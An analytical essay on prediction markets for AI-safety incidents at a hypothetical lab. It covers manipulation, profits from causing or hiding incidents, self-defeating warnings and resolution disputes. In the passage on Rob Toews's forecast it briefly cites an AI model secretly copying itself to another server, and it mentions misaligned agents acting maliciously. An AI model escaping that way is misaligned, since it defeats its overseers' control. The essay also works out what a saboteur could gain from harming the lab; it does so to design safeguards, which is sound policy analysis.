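The experiment doesn't refute Hanson and Oprea's model, in which traders know that a manipulator may be present and can pay to become better informed. The traders on Manifold had no warning and would have earned very little by correcting the price. The price changes were also small enough to look plausible, and Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that larger ones might not last. But many markets on AI harm are as small as the ones they moved, so a single price from such a market deserves little trust.

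### Whether L could hold down its own price

If the evidence supports a price of 10 cents for the Lab L contract but L wants investors to see 5 cents, L can trade to lower the price. With b at $10,000, the position it takes gains $541 if the regulator confirms no incident and loses $6,931 if it confirms one, so L's expected loss is $207. If other traders restore the price every week and L lowers it again, L expects to lose about $10,700 in a year. On the same assumptions, keeping the price at 5 cents when the risk is 40% would cost about $289,000 a year, which a company that trains advanced AI models could easily afford.

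In Hanson and Oprea's model, L's losses would attract better-informed traders, but here most of those people are L's own employees, who may not trade. Outsiders could also mistake persistent selling at low prices for a sign that an insider knows that nothing is wrong. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, prices did not recover at all when traders adopted the market price as their own belief.

However, commodities law prohibits manipulation, and if the regulator confirmed an incident, L would lose about $360,000 on a year of weekly trades that pushed the price from 10 cents to 5. That potential loss would give L another reason to keep an incident quiet.

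A reassuring public statement would cost Lab L even less than trading. Macey and Enriques regard false statements made to move a price as ordinary fraud. The same rule limits the outside researcher who buys contracts, publishes a test and then sells. In June 2026 a US court found Andrew Left, a well-known short seller, guilty of scheming to manipulate share prices. Prosecutors said his trades contradicted what he told the public about his positions. The researcher can publish an honest test while holding Lab L contracts, but shouldn't claim to be keeping them until 2027 while selling them.

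A sponsor can make all this harder by setting a higher b, since L's costs rise in proportion to b. The sponsor can also publish an AI forecast beside the price, so other traders notice when the price looks too low.

### When it pays to cause an incident

A trader can profit from causing an incident if

s × gain − (1 − s) × stake > cost of the act + d × penalty,

where s is the chance that the act leads to an official confirmation before the deadline, and d is the chance of getting caught. The gain is the trader's profit if the contract pays, and the stake is what they lose if it doesn't.

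On the Lab L contract, someone certain to cause a confirmed incident can gain at most $29,957, while someone certain to prevent one can gain at most $513. The gains differ because the contract opens at 5 cents, which implies a 95% chance of a year without a confirmed incident. A trader who guarantees such a year can correct the price by only 5 cents, while one who guarantees an incident can correct it by 95 cents. The gap between the two rewards is wider for less likely events.

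| Opening price | Most a trader can gain by causing the event | Most a trader can gain by preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | $6,931 | $6,931 |
| 5 cents | $29,957 | $513 |
| 0.1 cents | $69,078 | $10 |

A saboteur doesn't need much money to profit. A $1,000 stake brings a gain of $10,325, though collecting nearly all of the $29,957 requires a deposit of about $45,500.

This is a bad deal for most of L's staff. If losing the job would cost an engineer $300,000, a 10% chance of getting caught outweighs even the largest gain. Investigators would also look much harder for the cause of a serious incident than for the owner of a suspicious trading account, and prison would add to the penalty. The greater worry is people with little to lose, such as an anonymous hacker abroad, or someone who already wants to hurt L and would welcome the money.

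Neglect is harder to detect than sabotage, because many repairs are late for innocent reasons and a motive would be hard to prove. An engineer who puts off a repair might raise the chance of a confirmed incident from 5% to 30%, and could then expect to make $3,238 on the contract. A colleague who works overtime to lower the chance from 5% to 1% could expect to make only $247.

Some of the reward for "causing" the outcome pays for something useful, though. The contract settles on the regulator's confirmation, so a trader can make it pay out by finding and reporting an incident that L has hidden. That trader places the same order and receives the same money as one who causes an incident. A trader who bets against confirmation has a reason to help L hide an incident, although the reward is at most $513.

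The sponsor can't pay for information through the market without also offering a reward for causing harm, because the most a saboteur can win equals the most the sponsor can lose. To cover the researcher's $20,000 of tests, the sponsor needed a reserve of $489,000, so someone who caused the incident could win up to that amount.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson considered this problem in *Foul Play in Information Markets* (2006) by comparing prediction markets with stock and insurance markets. Those markets have long let people profit from disasters, with far more money at stake, but people have rarely caused disasters for that reason. If L's shares trade publicly and an incident would lower their price by 10%, someone could already make about $30,000 by shorting $300,000 of them before attacking L. The Lab L contract would then add little to what a wealthy saboteur can earn.

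The contract would add more to a poor trader's incentive to cause the harm than to a rich trader's, because a $1,000 stake earns roughly ten times its cost. Stock options can offer similar returns, but only on publicly traded companies. The contract also pays out on the harmful event itself, whereas a share price depends on many other things and might not fall after an incident.

The alternatives have the same weakness. For example, an engineer could plant a flaw in L's model and have a friend report it for a bounty. A bounty program can at least refuse to pay if the flaw looks deliberate, but an automated trader has already sold the contracts.

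### Payments that never reward harm

*Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* (Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo, 2009) looks for a way to pay forecasters without giving them a reason to cause harm. It requires that a forecaster never expect to earn more by making the bad outcome more likely. An ordinary scoring rule breaks this condition because it pays more for confident forecasts that turn out to be correct, and a forecaster can become certain of an incident by causing it.

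A bonus for a good outcome can repair the quadratic scoring rule. A forecaster who reports a probability r receives

K × [1 − (1 − r)²] if the source confirms an incident, and

K × [1 − r²] + K if it does not.

The extra K doesn't depend on r, so forecasters still maximize their expected payment by reporting their true belief q. That expected payment is K × [1 + (1 − q)²], which falls as q rises. If K is $10,000, a forecaster who thinks the chance of an incident is 5% expects $19,025, but would get only $10,000 after making the incident certain.

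This scheme is expensive for the sponsor. If 100 people take part, the sponsor pays $1 million in bonuses alone whenever the regulator confirms nothing, which is the most likely result. Shi, Conitzer and Guo prove that, in the worst case, any such scheme costs more than an ordinary one by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of participants. Roughly, this is because any participant might be able to cause the harm, so each must stand to lose enough to be deterred.

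Such a bonus also suits the Lab L contract badly, because the contract depends on what the regulator confirms. An engineer who discovered an incident would have a $10,000 incentive not to tell the regulator. The scheme would work better inside L if it covered only a few people and L settled the contract from complete logs that participants couldn't alter. It wouldn't deter an outsider who had never signed up and could bet on the same event elsewhere.

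### The market that DARPA cancelled

Fear of rewarding harm helped to end the Policy Analysis Market, a DARPA project meant to forecast coups, the stability of governments and other developments in the Middle East. Critics brought the example of a biological attack on Israel before Congress. Tom Daschle, the Senate's Democratic leader, said the program could give people an incentive to commit terrorism. The economist Joseph Stiglitz raised the same worry, and also warned that traders could manipulate a market with few participants to create false alarm or false security. The Pentagon cancelled the project in July 2003, within days of the first press reports.

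Rasooly and Rozzi, citing Hanson, who helped design the market, note that it would not have let people bet on where or when terrorists would attack. The critics were therefore partly objecting to a market that nobody planned to run. Since the market never opened, it offers no evidence about whether terrorists would have traded. Macey and Enriques would refuse a contract on a biological attack but see little wrong with one on regime change in Iran, which no ordinary trader could bring about.

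### Tampering with small events

The cases from 2025 and 2026 involve people who could easily decide the outcome. George Santos, a former member of Congress, traded on Kalshi in February 2026 on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. He also posted misleading messages about his plans to move the price. In July he agreed to give up $17,570, pay a penalty of $17,500 and stop trading for three years. If the $17,570 was his whole profit, trading like this makes money on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below about 50%, not counting the ban and the embarrassment.

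In November 2025, prosecutors charged two Major League Baseball pitchers with rigging individual pitches so that gamblers could win bets on them. A deliberately bad pitch looks like an accidental one, and the same is true of a deliberately late repair. The chief executive of a large cryptocurrency exchange ended an earnings call by reading out words people had bet he would say. Macey and Enriques also cite research on contracts that settle on a cryptocurrency's price at a particular moment. Trading in the currency jumps just before settlement, and its price then tends to reverse, as one would expect if traders were pushing it to win their bets.

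These cases are good evidence that some people will tamper with an outcome when it is easy and does no obvious harm. We can't infer much from them about whether someone would cause a serious AI incident for $10,000. But many AI contracts could be as easy to rig as contracts on an earnings call. An L employee might decide whether a product launches on Thursday or Friday, or whether a safety report uses a particular word.

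### Betting on a moratorium

One argument from online forums about AI risk is that a contract that pays if governments agree to a moratorium on advanced AI would reward the moratorium's opponents for blocking it. They could bet against the moratorium and make money if it failed.

At a price of 10 cents, Hanson's automated trader offers a larger reward for bringing about the moratorium than for blocking it. With b at $10,000, someone certain to bring it about could gain up to $23,026, while someone certain to block it could gain at most $1,054. On an ordinary exchange, the two sides have equal reason to lobby, because every "no" contract has a matching "yes" contract. If one side has bought a million "no" contracts at 90 cents, it will be $1 million better off if the moratorium fails than if it succeeds, and the holders of the matching "yes" contracts will be $1 million better off if it succeeds.

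The argument is stronger if blocking a moratorium is easier than agreeing to one. This is plausible, since one large country could prevent a worldwide moratorium by refusing to sign. Supporters may also overpay, like the pessimist who would pay 16.7 cents for a contract worth 10 cents, and their losses would go to people betting against the moratorium.

But AI companies already have a much stronger motive to oppose a moratorium, because it would stop them from building their products. A few million dollars in bets would hardly change how hard they lobby. A bet might have more influence on a single official with a deciding vote, who should not be trading on the question at all.

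### Refusing to list a contract

An insurer won't sell a stranger a policy on someone else's life, because the buyer would profit from that person's death. In Britain, the Life Assurance Act of 1774 made such policies void, and American courts took a similar view. Buyers need an insurable interest, meaning they would suffer a real loss if the insured event happened. Macey and Enriques want exchanges and regulators to take a similar approach to event contracts and refuse dangerous ones at the start, instead of waiting to punish people who cause harm.

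Under one proposal, a contract is corruption-prone if traders, or people under their influence, can materially affect the outcome. Exchanges would normally refuse contracts on a person's own actions, a referee's decision or a question that a compromised source will settle. They would also refuse contracts that concern gravely harmful events and have little forecasting value. An exchange could justify an exception with safeguards such as objective settlement rules, a ban on certain traders, independent verification or limits on bet size. A contract that helps people protect themselves against losses could also qualify.

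The Lab L contract resembles the contracts on website outages and power cuts that Macey and Enriques criticise, because an employee, and perhaps a hacker, could cause the event. An exchange could answer that an official source decides how the contract resolves, that L's staff may not trade and that L's customers could use the contract as insurance. It could also limit each trader's stake to $100. If the price opened at 5 cents, a saboteur could then gain at most $1,732, but a researcher who correctly put the chance of an incident at 40% would expect to make only $633. The limit reduces both rewards because someone who knows about an incident and someone who plans one make the same trade.

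A strict insurable-interest rule would go further and let people buy "yes" contracts only up to the amount they would lose in an incident. A customer who would lose $50,000 could then buy protection without ever gaining from harm to L. But the independent researcher, who would lose nothing, couldn't buy any contracts. The contract would become ordinary insurance, and nobody would earn money by discovering that the risk was higher than the price implied, which would defeat the purpose of a market meant to reveal risks. Macey and Enriques don't propose such a rule.

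### The new US rule

In the United States, the CFTC can prohibit event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. It proposed new rules for these decisions in June 2026 and approved the final version on 4 December, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026). The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication. Under it, the CFTC first decides whether a contract involves one of the listed activities, and then whether trading it would be contrary to the public interest. An abandoned 2024 proposal would have banned contracts involving these activities automatically, according to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026).

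A contract involves an activity only if an event within the activity determines how the contract settles. In its June proposal, the CFTC explained that a contract on whether someone will commit murder involves unlawful activity, but a contract on whether a court will convict a suspected fraudster does not, because the court's judgment is lawful. The proposal is stricter about vague contracts that could pay because of terrorism, assassination or war. A contract on whether a president leaves office by a certain date involves assassination unless its terms exclude departure by assassination. This rule could cover the kind of contract on regime change that Macey and Enriques find acceptable.

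The Lab L contract settles on a regulator's confirmation, which is a lawful act, so the CFTC might treat it like the contract on a conviction. But the CFTC also considered a contract that pays if a cyberattack shuts down New York's electricity transmission for more than a day and a US agency attributes it to a foreign state or a political group. It said this contract involves terrorism, even though its terms also require an official finding. An exchange would therefore be safer if it excluded attacks by states and political groups from the definition of a serious incident at L. The contract would then not cover some of the incidents people most want to know about, such as a foreign government stealing L's most advanced model.

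The CFTC could review a contract that pays if criminals use an AI model to black out a city, because it involves unlawful activity and, if the attackers had a political aim, terrorism. Macey and Enriques would probably refuse the contract because a trader could profit by carrying out the attack.

A contract on whether governments agree to an AI moratorium settles based on lawful government decisions, so it probably falls outside the listed activities. It would also do fairly well under the test for corruption-prone contracts if the agreement depended on many governments and the exchange barred the officials involved from trading.

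Under the June proposal, the CFTC would review contracts that do involve a listed activity by weighing how useful the price would be, how much the contract threatens the market's integrity and whether the exchange can run it properly. A contract on AI-assisted blackouts might be useful to utilities and insurers, who would like to know the risk, but it might also threaten the market's integrity. Exchanges have a separate duty to list only contracts that traders can't readily manipulate. That duty may matter more for the Lab L contract, because a careless or dishonest engineer could cause an incident that involves neither terrorism nor war.

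Under the proposal, the CFTC would have to begin a review within 10 days of a contract's listing and could take 90 days to decide. It could ask the exchange to suspend trading during the review but couldn't force it to. Someone could therefore buy the contract, cause the event and collect the money before the CFTC reached a decision.

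## Warnings that prevent the event they predict

A saboteur profits from the Lab L contract by causing an incident. But when an employee warns about a future incident, the contract pays the employee nothing if the regulator believes the warning and prevents the incident.

Many useful forecasts help prevent what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, gives the example of predicting an illness in order to prevent it. If the prediction helps the patient stay healthy, anyone who bet on the illness loses.

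### A price that can't be right

Suppose an engineer discovers a fault in L's model. If nobody acts, there is a 60% chance of a confirmed incident. If the regulator makes L fix the fault, the chance falls to 5%. The regulator knows only the market price, and it acts if the price is 30 cents or more.

At 50 cents, the regulator acts, so the contract is worth only 5 cents and traders should sell. At 20 cents, the regulator does nothing, so the contract is worth 60 cents and traders should buy. Traders should likewise sell at any other price above 30 cents and buy at any other price below it, so no price is consistent with the response it triggers.

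Hanson's automated trader quotes a price anyway, and the engineer can work out how to profit from it. The table assumes b is $10,000, the price starts at 5 cents and the engineer holds the contracts to the end.

| The engineer raises the price to | The regulator | Engineer's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 cents | Does nothing | +$9,382 |
| 30 cents | Acts | −$2,005 |
| 60 cents | Acts | −$6,975 |

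The engineer profits most by stopping trading just below the price that would get the fault fixed. Siemroth (2018), in *The informational content of prices when policy makers react to financial markets*, similarly warns that prices may not reveal information because the policy response hurts the traders who reveal it.

Real regulators are less predictable, which makes a consistent price possible but doesn't remove the conflict. If the regulator had a 50% chance of fixing the fault whatever the price, the contract would be worth 32.5 cents and the engineer could expect to make $3,777. With a 90% chance of a fix, those figures would fall to 10.5 cents and $245. The engineer would earn the most, $11,449, if the regulator was certain to do nothing.

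The problem doesn't arise if L has already had an incident and hidden it. If the regulator responds to the warning by investigating, it is more likely to confirm the incident, which makes the contract more valuable.

Successful warnings also make the market's record look bad. If the regulator acts whenever the price reaches 40 cents, and incidents follow only 5% of the time, traders will seem to have overstated the risk eightfold. Nobody could tell from those results alone whether the regulator prevented many incidents or acted on many false alarms.

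### Central banks and company boards

Economists encountered this problem when they considered using market forecasts to guide policy. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, studied a central bank that adjusts its policy until private forecasts of inflation match its target. If forecasters all expect the bank to succeed, they forecast the target, and the bank can no longer learn from the forecasts what to change. Bernanke and Woodford showed that strictly following such a policy is typically inconsistent with any equilibrium in which people forecast rationally. They concluded that a central bank ultimately needs its own model of the economy.

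*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) analyses this problem for company boards, bank supervisors and others who learn from the price of a company's securities. For example, a debt-free company might be worth $45 a share under its present chief executive. The board wants to replace the chief executive if that value is below $50, and doing so would add $10 a share. Traders who expect the replacement will pay $55. But they would also pay $55 for a company that is already worth that much under its present chief executive, so the board can't tell from the price whether it needs to act.

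In the model, traders collectively know the company's true value before any intervention. The board sees the share price and has its own estimate of that value, which can be wrong by up to a fixed amount. Intervening is costly for the board, so it wants to act only when the company is doing badly enough. It can't commit to a rule in advance, so it does whatever seems best once it has seen the price.

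The result depends on how accurate the board's own estimate is. If the estimate is always within $4 of the true value, the board can distinguish a $45 company from a $55 one, and there is an equilibrium in which it always makes the right choice. If the error can be $6, the board sometimes can't distinguish them, and no equilibrium exists. In general, such an equilibrium requires the largest error to be less than half of the value the intervention adds. Bond and colleagues interpret the lack of an equilibrium as a breakdown in trading, because dealers who quoted a price would lose money.

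In the model, an estimate that only just meets this standard can still lead boards that watch share prices to intervene too often, and supervisors who watch the price of a bank's debt to intervene too rarely.

Some evidence of the underlying effect comes from banking. Bond and colleagues cite a 2001 study which found that the debt of weaker banks rose in price after unexpectedly poor examination results, as would happen if investors expected supervisors to step in.

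A price of 5 cents on the Lab L contract could mean that L is safe, or that it has a dangerous fault which everyone expects the regulator to fix. The regulator would need good inspectors to tell which is true. If it had dismissed its inspectors because the market was cheaper, it could not tell from the price, even if traders knew everything about L.

### How much a regulator should rely on the price

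*Government intervention and information aggregation by prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2011) models traders who dislike risk and each have only part of the information. When a government uses its own information to help struggling companies, traders' results are less uncertain, so they bet more on what they know. They bet less if the government relies more on the price, which makes the price less informative. A government planning moderate help therefore does better if it can commit in advance to giving the price less weight than would seem best later.

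The two models differ on whether the government should publish what it knows. In the earlier one, publishing helps a moderately well-informed board, because traders can then predict what it will do. In the later one, publishing the government's information about a company reduces the traders' advantage and makes them trade less, while publishing its policy goals makes them trade more. The later model seems closer to the situation at L, where different employees know different things. It suggests that the regulator should explain what risks it considers unacceptable but keep its inspectors' latest findings private. But if it also published the price at which it would act, the engineer would know exactly at what price to stop trading.

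Companies' internal markets can have the same problem. Traders in a market at Siemens forecast that a software project would miss its deadline. If managers had responded by adding enough engineers to finish on time, those traders would have lost their bets. *When Can Decision Makers Learn from Financial Market Prices?* (Siemroth, 2021) shows that some corporate prediction markets are poorly designed for guiding decisions.

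### A second contract on the response

Bond and colleagues suggest adding a second contract that pays $1 if the decision-maker acts. If the Lab L contract costs 5 cents and the second contract costs 99 cents, L has a fault that the regulator is about to fix. If the second contract costs only 1 cent, L is probably safe. In the model, this works no matter how little the decision-maker knows on its own, as long as everyone can verify whether it acted.

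That result is stronger than what the other remedies in the model achieve, but it assumes that prices always reflect what traders collectively know. In a thin market, someone who knows nothing about L could buy the second contract at 10 cents, push its price up and alarm the regulator into acting. If b is $10,000, the trader could make up to $23,026 this way, without tampering with L's systems.

### Refunding trades when the regulator acts

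In a conditional market, the platform refunds all trades unless a stated condition holds. If the condition is that the regulator does not act, the price estimates the chance of an incident without intervention. The right price for a contract on L's fault is then 60 cents, which the regulator can understand.

But if the regulator acts at 60 cents, the engineer gets a refund and earns nothing for a warning that worked. With a 5% chance that the regulator fails to act, the engineer's expected profit is $572. If the engineer stops at 29 cents, the regulator does nothing, the trades stand, and the engineer still earns $9,382. Someone who raises a false alarm also gets a refund if the regulator acts on it, and so loses no money.

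Refunds also discourage people from looking for hidden flaws. The forum post *using betting markets to make decisions* describes a game in which a move that looks strong might have a devastating reply that takes a lot of work to find. If someone finds the reply and bets against the move, the player drops the move and everyone gets a refund. The person who found the reply earns nothing for the work, and people may bet on the move hoping that somebody else has checked it. If L used such a market to decide whether to release a model, a researcher who spent $20,000 on tests that stopped the release would not get that money back.

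If a regulator has its own inspectors and stays out only when they find nothing wrong, the trades stand only in the safer cases. The price will then be low, even if leaving a typical fault alone would be very dangerous.

### Leaving some decisions to chance

Hanson's decision market runs one conditional market for each option. The decision-maker chooses the option with the best forecast, and the platform refunds trades on the others. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) show in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* how this design can reward lying.

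In their example, a company is choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. The last trader knows that the chance for solar is one-third and agrees with the forecast for wind. If the trader corrects the solar forecast honestly, the company chooses wind, and the trader gets a refund on solar and earns nothing. If the trader corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. The platform then refunds the false bet on wind and pays the trader for the correction on solar.

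The remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts, and to increase the payments for unlikely choices. If an option has a 1% chance, the platform multiplies its payments by 100, so that traders expect the same reward whichever option the decision-maker prefers. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that no payment rule can make honest forecasting the uniquely best strategy for every trader unless every option has some chance of being chosen.

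For L's fault, the regulator would have to do nothing in a randomly chosen 1% of cases, even when the market price implied that danger was certain. An honest warning would earn the engineer an expected profit of $11,449 in the market on what happens if the regulator does nothing. But the engineer would have to deposit about $865,000, and the sponsor could lose almost $3 million. Reducing the chance of inaction to 0.1% would multiply the deposit and the sponsor's possible loss by ten.

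Even if someone found the money, no regulator could defend using a lottery to decide whether to ignore a fault that might kill thousands of people. Traders would expect the regulator to break its promise to follow the lottery, and the reward for honesty would disappear. Chen and colleagues accept that such promises aren't credible even in a hiring decision, where a manager would have to risk choosing the slower of two developers.

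Randomising inspections is easier to accept when a regulator can't inspect every company at once. If it can inspect only five of 20 AI companies each month, it has to leave out 15 anyway. It could use market prices to give riskier companies a higher chance of inspection, while leaving every company some chance of being inspected and some chance of being skipped.

A sponsor can avoid lotteries by paying one expert for a recommendation, as Chen and colleagues also propose. It could offer the expert $10,000 if L has no incident, minus $2,500 if the regulator intervenes. The expert gains from recommending action only if it would reduce the chance of an incident by more than 25 percentage points. For L's fault the reduction is 55 points, so recommending action raises the expert's expected pay by $3,000. However, the sponsor has to know whom to ask, and the expert also gains if L hides an incident.

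### Paying for the hazard instead of the harm

The most promising change is to bet on something that the regulator's response doesn't affect. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, propose paying forecasters for predicting evidence that the decision-maker will see whatever it decides. The evidence must be verifiable and related to the question that matters. The decision-maker can then choose the best option every time without distorting the payments.

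The contract on L could pay if an inspector finds the fault. Suppose an inspector has an 80% chance of finding a fault that exists. With b at $10,000 and the price at 5 cents, the engineer's best trade raises the price to 80 cents and has an expected profit of $19,064. The engineer keeps any profit even if the regulator then makes L fix the fault and no incident happens.

Inspections are expensive, so the sponsor might pay for one only if the price reaches 30 cents, and refund the trades otherwise. Unlike refunding trades when the regulator acts, this would penalize false alarms. Someone who raised the price to 30 cents without good reason would lose $3,054 when the inspector found nothing. But traders who knew L was safe would earn nothing by pushing the price below 30 cents, so a low price would be less reliable than a high one.

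L could also see the price rise and fix the fault before the inspector arrived. That would improve safety, but the engineer could lose money despite being right about the fault. The contract should therefore pay out based on whether the fault existed on a date before trading began, and L should have to preserve its logs.

Wang and Pfeiffer tested their approach only in simulations, where it performed about as well as a decision-maker who had all the forecasters' information. They assume that each person's evidence is independent and that forecasters don't collude with whoever supplies the evidence used for payment. An inspector who shared early findings with a friend who was forecasting would break the second assumption, which is one reason the choice of inspector matters.

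A bounty for evidence also pays out regardless of what the regulator does next, but only the inspection contract can reward an engineer who strongly suspects a problem without having proof.

### When a price makes the event more likely

A visible price can also cause the event it predicts. Suppose a contract pays if any leading AI company releases a model before finishing its safety tests. The chance is 10% if each company expects its rivals to wait, and 50% if each expects them to rush. If the companies treat a price of 30 cents or more as a sign that others are rushing, a price that high can raise the chance to 50%.

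Unlike the contract on L's fault, this one has two consistent prices, 10 cents and 50 cents. If the price starts at 10 cents, a trader with no information can raise it to 50 cents, start a race and expect to make $5,108. A panic could work the same way if customers or safety staff left a company because they expected others to leave.

*Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) examines when prices might have this effect. A focal point is something people coordinate on because they expect others to notice it too. Many people may privately suspect that a race is coming, but a public price lets each of them see that others suspect it as well. Nechepurenko expects the effect to be strongest when a price change lasts, people trust the market and no other forecast competes with it.

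The clearest examples come from finance. After a high inflation figure in April 2024, the market's implied chance of a US interest-rate cut in June fell from about 50% to 19.4% in a day, and traders and firms used the new probability in their decisions. In politics, Polymarket's odds that Joe Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% before his June 2024 debate to around 50% the next day. Nechepurenko does not claim that the odds caused him to withdraw, since donors and party leaders had also watched the debate.

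To identify influential price changes, Nechepurenko uses an index that multiplies measures of how long a change lasts, how much traders agree on its direction and how widely the trading is spread. After the debate, the price of a Trump victory on Polymarket jumped by 11 points, but four hours later it was only 2 points above its starting level. After the attempt to assassinate Trump in July, a similar jump lasted. The index therefore predicts that the second jump had more influence, but Nechepurenko had no direct data on how widely the trading was spread and did not measure whether the jumps changed people's behavior. One-sided trading also raises the index, although in a thin market it can be a sign of manipulation.

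Nechepurenko also argues that a market can become influential before it becomes reliable. Polymarket's election market attracted the most attention in the summer of 2024, when small trades could still move its price a lot. Nechepurenko cites a comparison of that year's election markets in which Polymarket's predictions were right 67% of the time, compared with 93% for PredictIt, a much smaller exchange that limited each trader's stake.

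AI companies have better sources on their rivals' plans than a thin market, so a price alone probably wouldn't start a race today. The risk would grow if journalists and executives treated one market as the standard measure of who was ahead. The sponsor could reduce this risk by publishing a weekly average instead of a live price. To raise the average, a trader would have to keep the price high for days while others bet against it. But a genuine warning would also take longer to reach the public.

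## Outcomes that are hard to verify

An inspection contract can reward an engineer for being right about a hidden fault, but only if somebody decides honestly whether the fault existed. That decision can go wrong because the contract's wording is vague, because people dispute the facts, or because only the company knows them. Careful drafting helps with vague wording, but it does little about an incident that the company never reports.

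### Betting on the judge

Rob Toews predicted in Forbes that the first real AI safety incident would happen in 2025. He thought it would probably harm nobody, and gave the example of a model secretly copying itself to another server. The creator of a Manifold market on the prediction, *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur*, promised to follow whatever Toews later decided, even if others disagreed. With the price at 40%, one trader wrote that they would gladly bet it down to 20% if the criteria were stricter and Toews weren't judging his own prediction. That trader thought half of the price reflected how generous the judge would be.

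The same trader then opened a stricter market on which AI safety incidents would occur in 2025. It defines a serious incident as one that causes a death, a serious injury or more than $100,000 in damage. An incident counts as caused by a misaligned AI agent only if someone shows unambiguously that the agent acted maliciously and on purpose. The critic who thought nothing would ever meet these criteria added that people would learn more from the result about the person resolving the market than about the question, and suggested starting each question with "Will I believe that". At one point Manifold's traders put the chance of a serious incident caused by a misaligned agent at 38%. This is close to the 40% in the Toews market, but a harmless escape could count only in the Toews market.

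Large real-money markets have the same problem. In June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket contract on a peace deal with Iran ended in dispute because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Questions about intentions are especially hard to resolve, and judging what an AI model intended would be even harder. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a Polymarket contract that defined an invasion of Venezuela as an offensive "intended to establish control" over some of its territory. After US forces captured Nicolás Maduro and left, Polymarket resolved the contract to "no".

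One way to avoid such arguments is to settle a contract by a label that somebody else assigns. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, gives the rules of a contract on whether ChatGPT would have an outage by 28 February 2026, on which 187 traders exchanged about $71,000. The contract paid if OpenAI's status page classified an incident as a partial or full outage when OpenAI marked it as resolved. Earlier labels didn't count, so OpenAI could change who got paid by switching an outage to a milder label before marking it as resolved.

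These rules are precise, but traders are betting on how OpenAI labels an outage as well as on whether one happens. That does little harm here because millions of people notice when ChatGPT stops working, and the rules also allow credible news reports as evidence. If L's own status page settled the Lab L contract, L could prevent a payout by leaving the incident off the page.

### When people dispute the facts

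Kalshi's staff settle its disputes. Polymarket sends its disputes to the holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who vote in proportion to how many tokens they own. Voters in the minority pay a penalty. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a republished Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a trader who bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not agree to a ceasefire. Israel then reached a truce with the Lebanese government. The trader argued that this wasn't a deal with Hezbollah, but he lost because 87% of the token vote was against him.

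The Journal found that at least one voter had money on the result in more than 300 disputes over the previous year, or nearly one in five. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets accounted for more than half of the votes. The foundation that oversees UMA says it has seen no credible evidence of manipulation, and Polymarket says that only 0.2% of its contracts go to a vote. One voter who routinely bet on disputed contracts told the Journal that people without a stake spend five minutes at most on research. He may be right that voters with a stake read the rules more carefully, but they could not find out by reading whether L has hidden an incident.

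The penalty for voting against the majority is meant to make the truth the safest vote, because each voter expects others to choose it too. But voters who expect a false answer to win have a reason to vote for it. In March 2025, people who had bet on a US–Ukraine mineral deal waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office, then pressed voters to resolve the contract to "yes". Astral Codex Ten reports that an employee objected two minutes before the vote closed, saw that it was too late and switched sides. The vote ended 99% for "yes", although there was no final deal.

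Bettors have also targeted the people who report the facts. On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh. People had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under the contract, intercepted missiles did not count. Those who had bet "no" therefore wanted Fabian to write that only debris had fallen.

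*Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) describes what followed. Someone circulated a forged email in which Fabian seemed to agree to a correction. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading him. A man who said he and others would lose $900,000 described Fabian's family and gave him 90 minutes to change the story. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the man's message, which the Washington Post had reviewed. Fabian refused and went to the police, and Polymarket banned the accounts involved.

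Someone who works for a source can also manipulate how a market is decided, and do it less visibly. Polymarket used maps from the Institute for the Study of War to decide bets on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. A few hours before the deadline, the map showed a Russian advance that had not happened. Polymarket paid the people who had bet on "yes", and the advance then disappeared from the map. The institute said the change was unapproved and dismissed a staff member.

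For the Lab L contract, the obvious person to bribe would be the official who decides whether an incident was serious. A false confirmation would pay a trader as much as a real one. The regulator could make bribery harder by having several officials decide together and publish their reasons.

### When only the company knows

In May 2026, Polymarket users were betting on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by the end of the month. It sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but didn't disclose this until 1 June. Polymarket said that confirmation after the deadline didn't count, although the contract was about when the sale happened, according to Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026). The Lab L contract avoids that dispute because it explicitly requires confirmation by 31 December 2027, but this makes its price depend on how well L keeps secrets.

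Suppose company L has an 8% chance of a serious incident and is open enough that the regulator would have a 90% chance of confirming one if it happened. A contract that pays $1 if the regulator confirms an incident at L should then cost 7.2 cents. A secretive rival has a 20% chance of an incident, but the regulator would have only a 20% chance of confirming it, so the same contract on the rival should cost 4 cents. An inspector who used these prices to decide where to go would visit L first, even though the rival is more likely to have an incident.

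Changes in the price can mislead in the same way. If L has a 20% chance of an incident and the regulator has a 50% chance of confirming it, the price should be 10 cents. The price should fall to 5 cents if L halves the chance of an incident, but also if L deletes enough logs to halve the chance of confirmation. An employee who learns of either change first can expect to make the same $167 by correcting the price. A law that forced companies to report every incident would raise the price to 20 cents without making L more dangerous.

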